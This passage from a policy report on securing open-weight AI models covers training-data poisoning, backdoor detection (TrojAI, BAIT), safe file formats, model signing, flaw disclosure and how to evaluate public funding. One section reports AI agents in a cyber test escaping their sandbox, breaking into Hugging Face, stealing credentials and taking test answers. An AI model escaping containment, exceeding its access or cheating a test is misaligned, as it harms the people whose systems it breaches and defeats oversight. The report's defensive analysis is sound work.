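Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. If that share were 0.1%, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 such documents. One person could plant the 250 that were actually needed. However, the largest open-weight models are now about 200 times larger than any in the experiment, and teaching a model to produce gibberish may be easier than teaching it to do something useful to an attacker, such as adding a security hole to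 the code it writes.

The experiment suited a public-private partnership. It took 72 training runs, and each run at the largest size would cost about $36,000 by the rule of thumb used earlier for data filtering. The weakness affects every developer, so no single company gains much by paying to measure it.

Screening the data helps, but an attacker can make up for it by planting more documents. If a screen catches 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 5,000, which a program could write in an afternoon. A hub should therefore also record where each document came from. If somebody later finds a poisoned website, the hub can work out which of its models were trained on text from it.

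### Finding backdoors in finished models

A hospital that has only a model's weights cannot check the training text, so it needs a way to find a backdoor in the model itself. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on this problem through its TrojAI programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results.

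The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared sets of clean and backdoored models. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors and submitted them as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds used language models.

Most of the detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works much less well on large models, where a backdoor changes only a tiny part of the model. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave in a consistent way. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

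TrojAI scored detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the best trigger-inversion results from five of the rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 |
| September 2021 | Question answering | 0.92 |
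| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Network traffic analysis | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00 |

One of the four teams with perfect scores on language models used a method called BAIT. A model backdoored to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for a sentence that the model keeps completing. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT would probably miss a backdoor with no fixed sentence, such as one that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

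Even small changes to the backdoors can defeat these detectors. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors, which all had perfect scores, on models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Such triggers matter because an attacker whose model serves a million people does not need one that works every time. However, the test used only 12 models, and detectors in an earlier question-answering round lost little accuracy in a similar test.

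Clean models also cause false alarms. An image classifier trained mainly on pictures of cows in fields may report a cow in any picture of grass. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans. An attacker can exploit some of them just like planted ones, so it may not matter much to a hospital whether anyone intended the flaw.

Removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored attempts by a measure called fidelity:

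fidelity = ((*A* − *A*′) / *A*) × (*Q*′ / *Q*),

where *A* and *A*′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and *Q* and *Q*′ are the model's scores on ordinary tasks. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95% to 5% and the model's test score falls from 80 to 76, the fidelity is 0.90. That sounds good, but the trigger still works one time in twenty. Several methods scored well, and none could guarantee that a model was clean.

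NIST warns that scores on the TrojAI leaderboard apply only to the set of models tested and do not measure a detector's general quality. The programme also left out reasoning models, agents, and language models above about seven billion parameters. Detection may also have a theoretical limit, because cryptographers proved in 2022 that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. A clean scan therefore helps rule out crude backdoors but is only weak evidence against an attack by a capable state.

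### What a scan of 10,000 models would find

Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These rates are illustrative, since nobody knows how common backdoors are.

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

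Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. In general, if a share *p* of models have one, the detector catches a share *s* of those and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If an engineer needs two days to investigate each flagged model, all 585 would take one person about five years. Publishing the list without investigating would damage the reputations of 495 wrongly flagged models.

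A second, equally accurate detector whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's would cut the list to about 106 models, 81 of them backdoored, but the hub would miss 19 backdoors instead of 10. Both detectors might react to the same accidental shortcuts, which would make the improvement smaller.

Starting with the most downloaded models would be more sensible. About 1.5% of repositories on Hugging Face account for nearly all downloads. If the same pattern held here, the hub could scan the 150 most downloaded models and expect seven or eight false alarms, which two engineers could investigate in less than two weeks.

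### Safe file formats

Many older model files use pickle, the Python programming language's standard way of saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can run other programs. Opening a malicious file can therefore give its author control of the computer, even if no one runs the model.

Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, shape, number type and position, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run.

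Hugging Face, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit safetensors, and published the results in 2023. The auditors found no serious flaw that would let a file run code. They did find imprecise parts of the specification and missing checks, which allowed someone to build a file that other programs would read as a different type. After the developers fixed these problems, Hugging Face began making safetensors the default, so a single audit benefited a large share of people who download models, at little cost to its funders.

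NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* states that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which maintains a widely used set of tools for training models. Moving the format there would make its upkeep less dependent on one company.

Safetensors protects only the weights. A download may also include Python scripts and templates for formatting prompts, and some loading programs will run them if the user agrees. After OpenAI published its Privacy Filter model in April 2026, someone uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face with a script that installed malware. The malware stole browser sessions, file-server passwords and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases from people who loaded the imitation during an 18-hour period. The security firm HiddenLayer linked the campaign to six other uploads from a single account, some named after popular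 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Users should load unfamiliar models on an isolated machine and refuse to run any code that comes with them.

### Signatures and provenance records

A user can check that a download is intact by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, with the hash that many sites publish next to the file. This catches accidental damage, but an attacker who controls the site can replace both the file and the hash.

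To sign a model digitally, the developer computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and refuses to load the model if anything differs. An attacker who breaks into the download site can change the files but cannot produce a valid signature for them.

In April 2025, OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool developed with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Developers can sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to a verified account and records it in a public log. Developers who monitor the log can spot signatures that nobody on their team made.

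A signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the result. The person who uploaded the false Privacy Filter could also have signed it under another name, so users have to know whose signature to expect. Most people will never check signatures by hand, so download software should check them automatically and show a clear warning when one is missing.

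Signed provenance records also cover a model's history. If a hospital fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen on its letters, every hash changes and Alibaba's signature no longer matches. The hospital can sign a new statement that gives the hashes of the original model and the training data, the software version, and the name of whoever did the work. If Alibaba later announces a flaw, the hospital can check whether its model descends from the faulty one.

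Such records matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, and that any participant can add a backdoor. But a signed statement can still be false, since someone who adapts a model can leave out a dataset. Casper and colleagues list proving how a model was really trained as an unsolved problem. A hub can at least require complete records from the teams it funds and check a few by repeating part of the training.

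### Prizes for repairing software

The programs that load and run models have the same kinds of bugs as other software. The best evidence on repairing such bugs automatically comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The contest covered bugs in ordinary C and Java programs, not flaws in model weights.

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to find flaws in real open-source programs, prove the flaws existed and write patches, all without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the programs so they would know the right answers. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, describes the final as the largest evaluation of such systems.

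In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, teams worked on programs with 54 million lines of code and 63 planted flaws, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Together, they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, including one that the program's maintainers were already fixing. They wrote patches for 11, all in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

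DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, where a task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or a judgement on someone else's bug report. This is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw, because those were separate tasks and several teams often worked on the same flaw. In total, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, which is still cheap for a serious flaw. Neither average includes the cost of building the systems. The top three teams won $8.5 million, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models.

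The teams published all seven systems as open-source software, but more than six months later hardly anyone else could use them. Each system depended on its own team's infrastructure and on the contest's cloud set-up, which the organisers had shut down. DARPA and ARPA-H had added $1.4 million for putting the tools into practice, compared with the contest's prize pool of about $30 million.

Adoption has improved since then. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that OpenSSF was accepting OSS-CRS, a standard framework for running the contest systems. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, which came out of the contest, and has accepted a third tool. FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev. This is good evidence that the tools work outside the contest, but it does not show that many maintainers run them themselves.

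People still need to check AI-written patches. A second summary on daily.dev cites research in which 20–40% of these patches were wrong even though they had passed automated tests. For example, a patch may stop a crash by disabling the feature that crashed.

A hub could use these systems on the software that runs open-weight models, though much of it is in Python and C++, which the contest did not test. Backdoors in a model are different because there is no single faulty line to correct among a trillion weights. An engineer can check a software patch by rerunning the input that broke the program, but nobody can do that for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A prize for removing planted backdoors would still be worth trying, since judges would know the triggers. The funder should reserve perhaps a quarter of the money to make the winning tools usable by other people.

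### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company and OpenAI have published separate accounts that together explain most of what happened.

The incident began while OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, using a test called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. They had no direct internet access and could only install software through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to break out, and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

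The models got into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the site processed uploads, one involving a loading script that came with the data and the other a template in a settings file. The models used these weaknesses to run their own code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. OpenAI later found that the models had taken test answers from a production database.

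Hugging Face later published a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that included roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems. An AI-assisted alarm system detected the intrusion. Staff closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When the company announced the incident on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

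Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models to work out what the agents had done. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which let them analyze the records without sending the stolen passwords in them to an outside provider. The model helped them finish in hours what would usually take days.

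Supporters of open models have made the incident sound more one-sided than it was. The Linux Foundation wrote that Hugging Face could respond only because it had open models. Hugging Face said GLM-5.2's role was to analyse the records, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders. This is another option, but defenders who rely on it still have to send sensitive records to an outside company. Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a capable local model before an emergency is sound, and a hub could do this for hospitals and small agencies.

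Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed any public models or datasets. The agents were looking for test answers, but a different attacker might have used the same access to alter a popular model. Hashes posted on the site would have given little protection, because the attacker might have changed them too. Signatures made with the developers' own keys would have exposed the change to anyone who checked them.

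The incident is also a warning for public testing services, which have to remove safeguards to measure what models can do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Testing services should have someone monitoring these tests at all hours who can stop them.

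### Disclosing flaws when nobody can recall the model

Software companies usually handle flaws through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the developer prepares a fix, and they publish the flaw and the fix together, often within 90 days. Developers of open-weight models can follow most of these steps, but publication achieves less.

Casper and colleagues compare two cases from 2025. When testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. With gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

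Whether users switch to a fixed version of a model depends on who the flaw hurts. A hospital with a backdoored model will want to replace it once it learns of the problem, but someone who uses a model to write malware will keep the old copy because its safeguards are weak. Warnings and updates are therefore worth funding to protect users from flaws that harm them, but they do almost nothing to prevent misuse.

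Suppose a researcher tells a hub that a certain phrase makes its model leak patients' names. The hub could respond in five steps.

1. **Confirm the flaw.** Staff reproduce it on a signed copy and work out which versions and adapted models have it.
2. **Warn the largest hosts privately.** A few companies serve the model to many customers, and they can block the phrase the same day.
3. **Publish a warning.** It should give the hashes of the affected files, the likely harm and a temporary remedy.
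4. **Release a replacement.** The hub signs the new version and reruns the full set of tests, including the tampering tests.
5. **Mark the old version.** Download software should warn anyone who requests it, but researchers may still need it to reproduce earlier results.

The third step is the hardest. If the warning includes the phrase, all users can filter it out, but any attacker can use it against those who haven't done so. Leaving the phrase out may not keep it secret for long, since attackers can compare the old and new weights, much as they can already use GLM 5.3 to work out an attack from a software fix. The hub should give the hosts a few days to act and then publish the phrase, because small users have no other way to protect themselves.

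Old copies of a faulty model will remain in use long after a corrected version is released. For illustration, if 100,000 organisations run the faulty model and 30% of those still using it replace it each month, about 12,000 will still have it after six months. The last to update are likely to be those with the fewest technical staff. Adapted versions take longer to replace because their owners have to repeat their own fine-tuning on the corrected model. Provenance records and a simple mailing list would help the hub find these owners.

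### Who should maintain the fixes

Companies have begun to share the work of handling flaws in ordinary open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June with backing from 19 organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its founders promise engineers as well as money. Akrites runs a shared response team and a single process for reporting flaws, so that volunteer maintainers do not receive the same report from ten companies.

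Volunteers need the help because AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. Varun Badhwar, who runs Endor Labs, said at the launch that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months. Endor Labs sells security tools and did not publish the count behind this figure. AWS and four other companies have separately given $12.5 million to help open-source projects handle the surge in reports.

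Akrites also promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for important programs, but only when they have no active maintainer. Under its announcement, fixes go back to the original project on its maintainers' terms. Wheeler (2026) cited the announcement in reply to a developer on a security mailing list who had heard that Akrites would publish its own version of any program whose maintainers worked too slowly. Akrites will need a clear rule for deciding when a program has no active maintainer, so that it does not mistake a volunteer's month-long holiday for abandonment.

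None of this covers model weights. Akrites can repair the program that runs a model, but it has not offered to retrain one. Retraining should first be the developer's responsibility, because the developer has the training data, the code and saved copies of the model. But developers go out of business, lose interest in old models or decide that a fix is not worth the cost. A publicly funded hub could then maintain the few models that hospitals, schools and agencies depend on most.

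The hub could do this properly only for fully open models. With Qwen or Kimi, it could only fine-tune the model to suppress the flaw, sign the result and warn users that further fine-tuning might bring the flaw back.

Funders can make it easier to fix flaws after release by setting requirements beforehand. A grant could require the developer to name a contact for flaw reports, promise fixes for a set period (perhaps three years), and deposit the training code, data records and saved copies of the model with the hub. If the developer then disappears, the hub's engineers will have what they need to retrain the model.

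## Measuring whether a hub works

A hub can spend its budget, publish many papers and release a popular model without making open models harder to misuse. To find out what it achieved, an evaluator has to measure the security and reliability of open models and estimate what they would have been without the hub.

### From money spent to harm avoided

| Level | Examples | What the figures can hide |
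|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Money, computing time, staff | Whether anyone used them well |
| Outputs | Papers, tools, test sets, models | Whether anyone outside the hub needed them |
| Adoption | Developers who build in a safeguard; hospitals that check signatures | Whether the safeguard works |
| Outcomes | More effort needed for misuse; fewer compromised deployments; fewer errors | Whether the hub caused the change |

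Grant totals measure spending rather than results. For example, NGI's *Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source Software Development* reports that the EU's Next Generation Internet programme gave €140 million to more than 1,200 projects between 2019 and 2024, or about €117,000 per project. These figures don't show whether any software became safer.

Download counts are only a rough guide to adoption. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for work on widely used open-source software, including curl, a tool for transferring data. The fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) warns that download counts could misstate the number of users by billions for tools built into phones.

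Download counts are an even worse measure of security. They include attackers as well as hospitals, and they do not show which users kept the safeguards. If a model has a backdoor, a higher count means that more users are exposed to it.

Governments fund open-source software partly to support digital sovereignty, domestic software markets and national competitiveness (Osborne, 2024, *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding*). A hub could achieve all of these goals and still fail at security, so its funder should decide before it opens which outcomes will count as success.

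### Measuring the outcomes

**Effort needed for misuse.** Outside testers can attack a model and record the cheapest method that works, counting money, expert time and data. But attackers can choose among models. If *c*(*m*) is the cost of misusing model *m*, the cost of obtaining a harmful ability of level *k* is

*C*(*k*) = min *c*(*m*), over all available models *m* that have at least that ability.

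If a hub raises the cost for its own model from $200 to $20,000 but the cost for an equally capable model is still $200, *C*(*k*) stays at $200. The hub should report both figures to show that its safeguard works but has not yet made the public safer.

The number of reported compromised deployments can rise while security improves, because better monitoring detects a larger share of them. For example, hospitals might report 20 compromised models in a year when they detect a fifth of all cases, and 40 the next year, when they detect four-fifths. The reported number has doubled, although the true number has halved from 100 to 50. An evaluator can avoid this problem by inspecting a random sample of installations each year, using the same method every time.

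To measure errors, the evaluator needs realistic tasks, such as a fixed collection of discharge letters, and should include models that hospitals have already adapted. Rare errors require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1%, the evaluator needs about 2,300 letters for each version of a model, or fewer if it tests both versions on the same letters.

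### What the hubs have reported so far

NAIRR has given US researchers computing time since January 2024, long enough for a serious evaluation. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* credits the programme with driving innovation and economic growth, but NSF leads it. Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) presents insights from a meeting that Internet2 organised with NSF money. Neither body is an independent evaluator. NAIRR is also not devoted to open-weight models.

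Several hubs devoted to open-weight models are too new for anyone to have measured lasting effects. OMAI's computers began operating in May 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance began in July, and Genesis-Science-1 had not appeared by early December.

The test scores and download counts for Ai2's Olmo models do not show what difference OMAI's funding made. *Deep Ignorance* provides better evidence of cause and effect because it compared matched models trained with and without a data filter. However, it measured the effect of the filter, not the effect of an institution. The same researchers might have done the same work with an ordinary grant.

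The best evidence on whether this kind of public funding works therefore comes from older programmes in other technologies.

### Sematech, a chip consortium

Fourteen US chip makers formed Sematech in 1987 to improve how they made semiconductors. The US government paid just under half of Sematech's budget of about $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

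*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two ways the consortium might have affected its members' research spending. Members should have spent more overall if it committed them to research that also helped their rivals, and less if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other companies in a sample of 71 firms, using data from 1970 to 1993. They adjusted for each firm's usual spending, its age and changes that affected the whole industry.

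Research spending by Sematech's members fell by about 1.4% of sales, or roughly $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the companies had stopped duplicating one another's work, which in their view gave the government no reason to subsidise the consortium. Their estimates of its effect on productivity were too imprecise to be informative.

The study has serious limits. The sample included only six of Sematech's fourteen members, and because companies chose whether to join, members may have differed from other firms in ways the adjustments missed. The method also could not detect a change in spending that Sematech caused equally at member and non-member firms.

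Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reran the analysis and could not reproduce many of the results. The headings on two sets of estimates were swapped, and one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their own estimates were still imprecise. They thought the data suggested that members spent somewhat less, but warned that this does not settle whether the subsidy was justified.

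A fall in AI spending would be just as hard to interpret. Say ten developers each spend $2 million a year on the same tampering tests, and a hub then runs the tests for all ten for $4 million a year. Total spending falls by $16 million, and the developers learn just as much. But spending would fall by the same amount if the hub spent its $4 million testing only three of the ten models and the developers stopped testing the rest. So an evaluator has to record which tests the hub and developers ran as well as what they spent.

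Simpler and more persuasive evidence is that Sematech's members contributed more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. They evidently thought the consortium was worth the money. This does not show that the subsidy was necessary, because the companies might have been willing to pay the full cost from the start.

### Research grants to small firms

The best-designed study, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), examines the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives firms a first grant to test an idea and lets the winners apply for a larger one. It uses the Department of Energy's confidential rankings of applicants to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost.

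The comparison is convincing because the department's officials ranked applicants without knowing how many would win, so they could not place a favourite just above the cut-off. Each competition had about ten applicants, and a separate office set the number of winners, which averaged 1.7. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, also found that a firm's rank did not predict its later success after controlling for the award.

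Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, studied more than 4,500 firms that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. The study found that a first grant raised a firm's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%.

| Outcome | First grant, up to $150,000 | Second grant, up to $1 million |
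|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled |
| Employees | Up about 19% | No significant effect |
| Payroll | Up about 29% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up about 15% | No significant effect |

The smaller grants did more per dollar. Howell argues that these grants paid for prototypes, which let firms show investors that a technology worked. The effects were larger for young firms, and each earlier award a firm had won reduced the effect on patents by about 20%.

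The evidence on second grants is weaker. Each competition had too few applicants to compare narrow winners with narrow losers, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. This should have made the grants look more effective than they were, but the effects on growth were still too small to detect. One reason may be that many first-grant winners didn't apply. Howell (2023), in *Evidence on SME Financing from the Cutting Edge of Economic Research*, reports that almost 40% of them never sought a second grant, and that these were disproportionately firms with venture capital.

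These outcomes measure how well the firms did. Howell had no data on whether anyone deployed the technologies, and the 2014 version found signs that other inventors had learned little from the work. A hub for open models exists largely to benefit people who never pay for it, so it could fail even if every firm it funds prospers.

Other studies are less favourable. *Public financing of risky early-stage technology* (2012), a dissertation on the same US programme, estimated that each grant dollar added only about 84 cents of research spending, because firms cut their own by about 16 cents. It found no significant effect on firms' ability to attract outside capital, which contradicts Howell. Santoleri and colleagues list five studies of research grants that found no effect, and two more that found no average effect but large differences between groups of firms. Given these mixed results, a hub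 cannot assume from another programme's success that its own grants will work.

### Public money for open-source security

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) estimated how the Sovereign Tech Fund's money affected four early projects: curl, tools for the Fortran programming language, and the main services that distribute Python and Ruby software. The study followed 12 code repositories from these projects and used the history of 62 similar unfunded repositories to predict how each of the 12 would have developed without the money.

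Recorded code changes were 144% higher than predicted, accepted proposals for changes were 176% higher, and newly reported issues were 249% higher. The number of contributors hardly changed, and the study found no significant change in the number of issues closed. New releases appeared to fall by almost half, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance and the prediction for releases was poor. The money seems to have let existing developers do more work without bringing in new people.

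The results warrant caution because Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund and the margins of error are wide. The study also tested seven outcomes, which increases the chance that one looks significant by luck. After a standard correction for this, only the rises in code changes and new issues remain significant. Most importantly, the study did not measure security, and extra code can introduce flaws as well as fix them.

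OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, provides more direct evidence on security. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers steal secret keys from servers. At the time the project had no full-time developers and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. A Linux Foundation initiative then paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers.

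*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found that by the end of 2016 the monthly number of code changes to OpenSSL had tripled, the code had become simpler, and the team had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. People reported 66 vulnerabilities in the sixteen years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. Reports rose because people had started looking for vulnerabilities, so an evaluator who simply counted them would wrongly conclude that the money had made OpenSSL less secure.

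Four developers seem to have achieved a great deal on OpenSSL, but the project received money and worldwide attention at the same time. As with the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

Funders' motives also make hubs harder to evaluate. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examined projects supported by the Sovereign Tech Agency and one other funder, and concluded that neither security nor sustainability alone explained the funders' choices. An evaluator who assumes that every grant was made for security will misjudge such a programme.

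### What carries over to AI

The open-source evidence is most relevant to a hub that maintains testing tools and the software that runs models. Such a hub can reasonably expect its money to buy more work from existing maintainers, and should budget separately for recruiting new ones. The OpenSSL result is a poor guide to preventing misuse, because an attacker can keep using old weights after the hub releases better ones.

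Howell's results support giving small first grants to new teams with an untested safeguard. They provide little evidence about funding a large training run, which $150,000 could not cover. The weak results for second grants are not evidence against paying for upkeep, because upkeep is meant to serve users, not to make a firm grow.

Later work by Howell and colleagues on US defence grants suggests that open calls help partly because applicants can propose ideas the government has not thought of. A hub could leave part of each funding round open to such ideas.

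Sematech's experience suggests that funders can test the value of tools companies use themselves by gradually withdrawing the subsidy and seeing whether the companies keep paying. The test does not work for protection against misuse. Companies may stop paying for an effective safeguard because the people it protects are not their customers.

### An evaluation plan fixed before launch

The funder should publish the plan, name one main outcome and hire an outside evaluator before it awards any money. Otherwise the hub can later choose whichever result looks best.

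1. **Measure a baseline.** Outside testers attack the 20 most-used open models, inspect a sample of installations and count errors on fixed tasks. They repeat this every year with both the original attacks and the newest ones. The original attacks show whether models have improved, and the newest show whether attackers have improved faster.
2. **Follow narrowly rejected applicants.** Reviewers rank the proposals, and someone else sets the cut-off. Every applicant agrees in advance to share data. Domenech Burin thought shortlisted projects that missed out on funding would make the best comparison group, but could not use them because they had not given consent.
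3. **Train matched models.** For each important safeguard, the hub trains one model with it and one without, and repeats the pair to allow for chance. Three pairs at the size used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $240,000 at the earlier estimate of $40,000 a run.
4. **Pay for outside replication.** A second team receives the tool and its instructions, without help from the people who built it. Organisers can plant some of the flaws, as in the AI Cyber Challenge.
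5. **Agree when to stop.** The funder writes down which results would end the programme while nobody yet has a job to defend.

The Alignment Project nearly had a comparison group for the second step, because 41 of its shortlisted proposals went unfunded. If everyone consented, an evaluator could track those proposals alongside the funded ones.

A lottery would be fairer still. The hub could fund the outstanding proposals, reject the poor ones and choose among the rest at random. Reviewers may dislike this, but the energy officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so choosing by lottery there might have worked almost as well.

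Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones can understate the benefit of open tools, because the rejected teams can also use any good safeguard that a funded team publishes. The comparison can show whether grants produce tools that people want, but only the yearly attacks and inspections can show whether open models have become safer.

### Why one round may not be enough

In a hypothetical example, a hub funds 40 projects and also tracks 40 that it narrowly rejected. It counts a project as a success if at least three outside organisations still use its tool a year after release.

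| Group | Projects | Tools that developers adopt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Narrowly rejected | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The difference is 20 percentage points. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *n* is the number of projects in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

The confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so the grants may have doubled the success rate or achieved nothing. Even if the true effect is 20 points, a round this size has only about a 45% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 95 projects in each group, or nearly 400 if the true effect is 10 points.

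If three rounds produced the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 8 and 32 points. If only the ten projects closest to the cut-off on each side were comparable, it would instead run from −23 to 63 points. Howell could use this method because the Department of Energy had almost two decades of applications, whereas a hub may have three years before its funder wants an answer. Several hubs could pool their results if they defined success the same way.

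The comparison also changes the cost per adopted tool. At the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000, 40 projects cost £18 million, or £750,000 for each of 24 adopted tools. If 16 of those tools would have appeared anyway, the funding produced only eight more, at £2.25 million each.

### When to end the programme

A statistically insignificant result is a bad reason to close a hub, since a small round will often miss a real effect. The funder could instead decide in advance on the smallest effect worth paying for, say 10 points. It would end the grants if the whole interval fell below 10, and keep them if the whole interval was above zero and the best estimate was at least 10. Otherwise it would pay for another round, up to a limit of three. In the example, the hub would get a second round.

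Checking for success after every round makes a false positive more likely. With three checks at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of wrongly declaring success at least once rises to about 11%. Using a threshold of about 2% at each check brings it back to roughly 5%.

A funder should not continue a programme just because developers have adopted its tools. If outside testers can still defeat the programme's safeguards after three years at no greater cost than at the start, the tools do not work, and the funder should stop paying for that line of research. It should also withdraw if companies take over the work at their own expense, and move the money to protections that have no paying customers.
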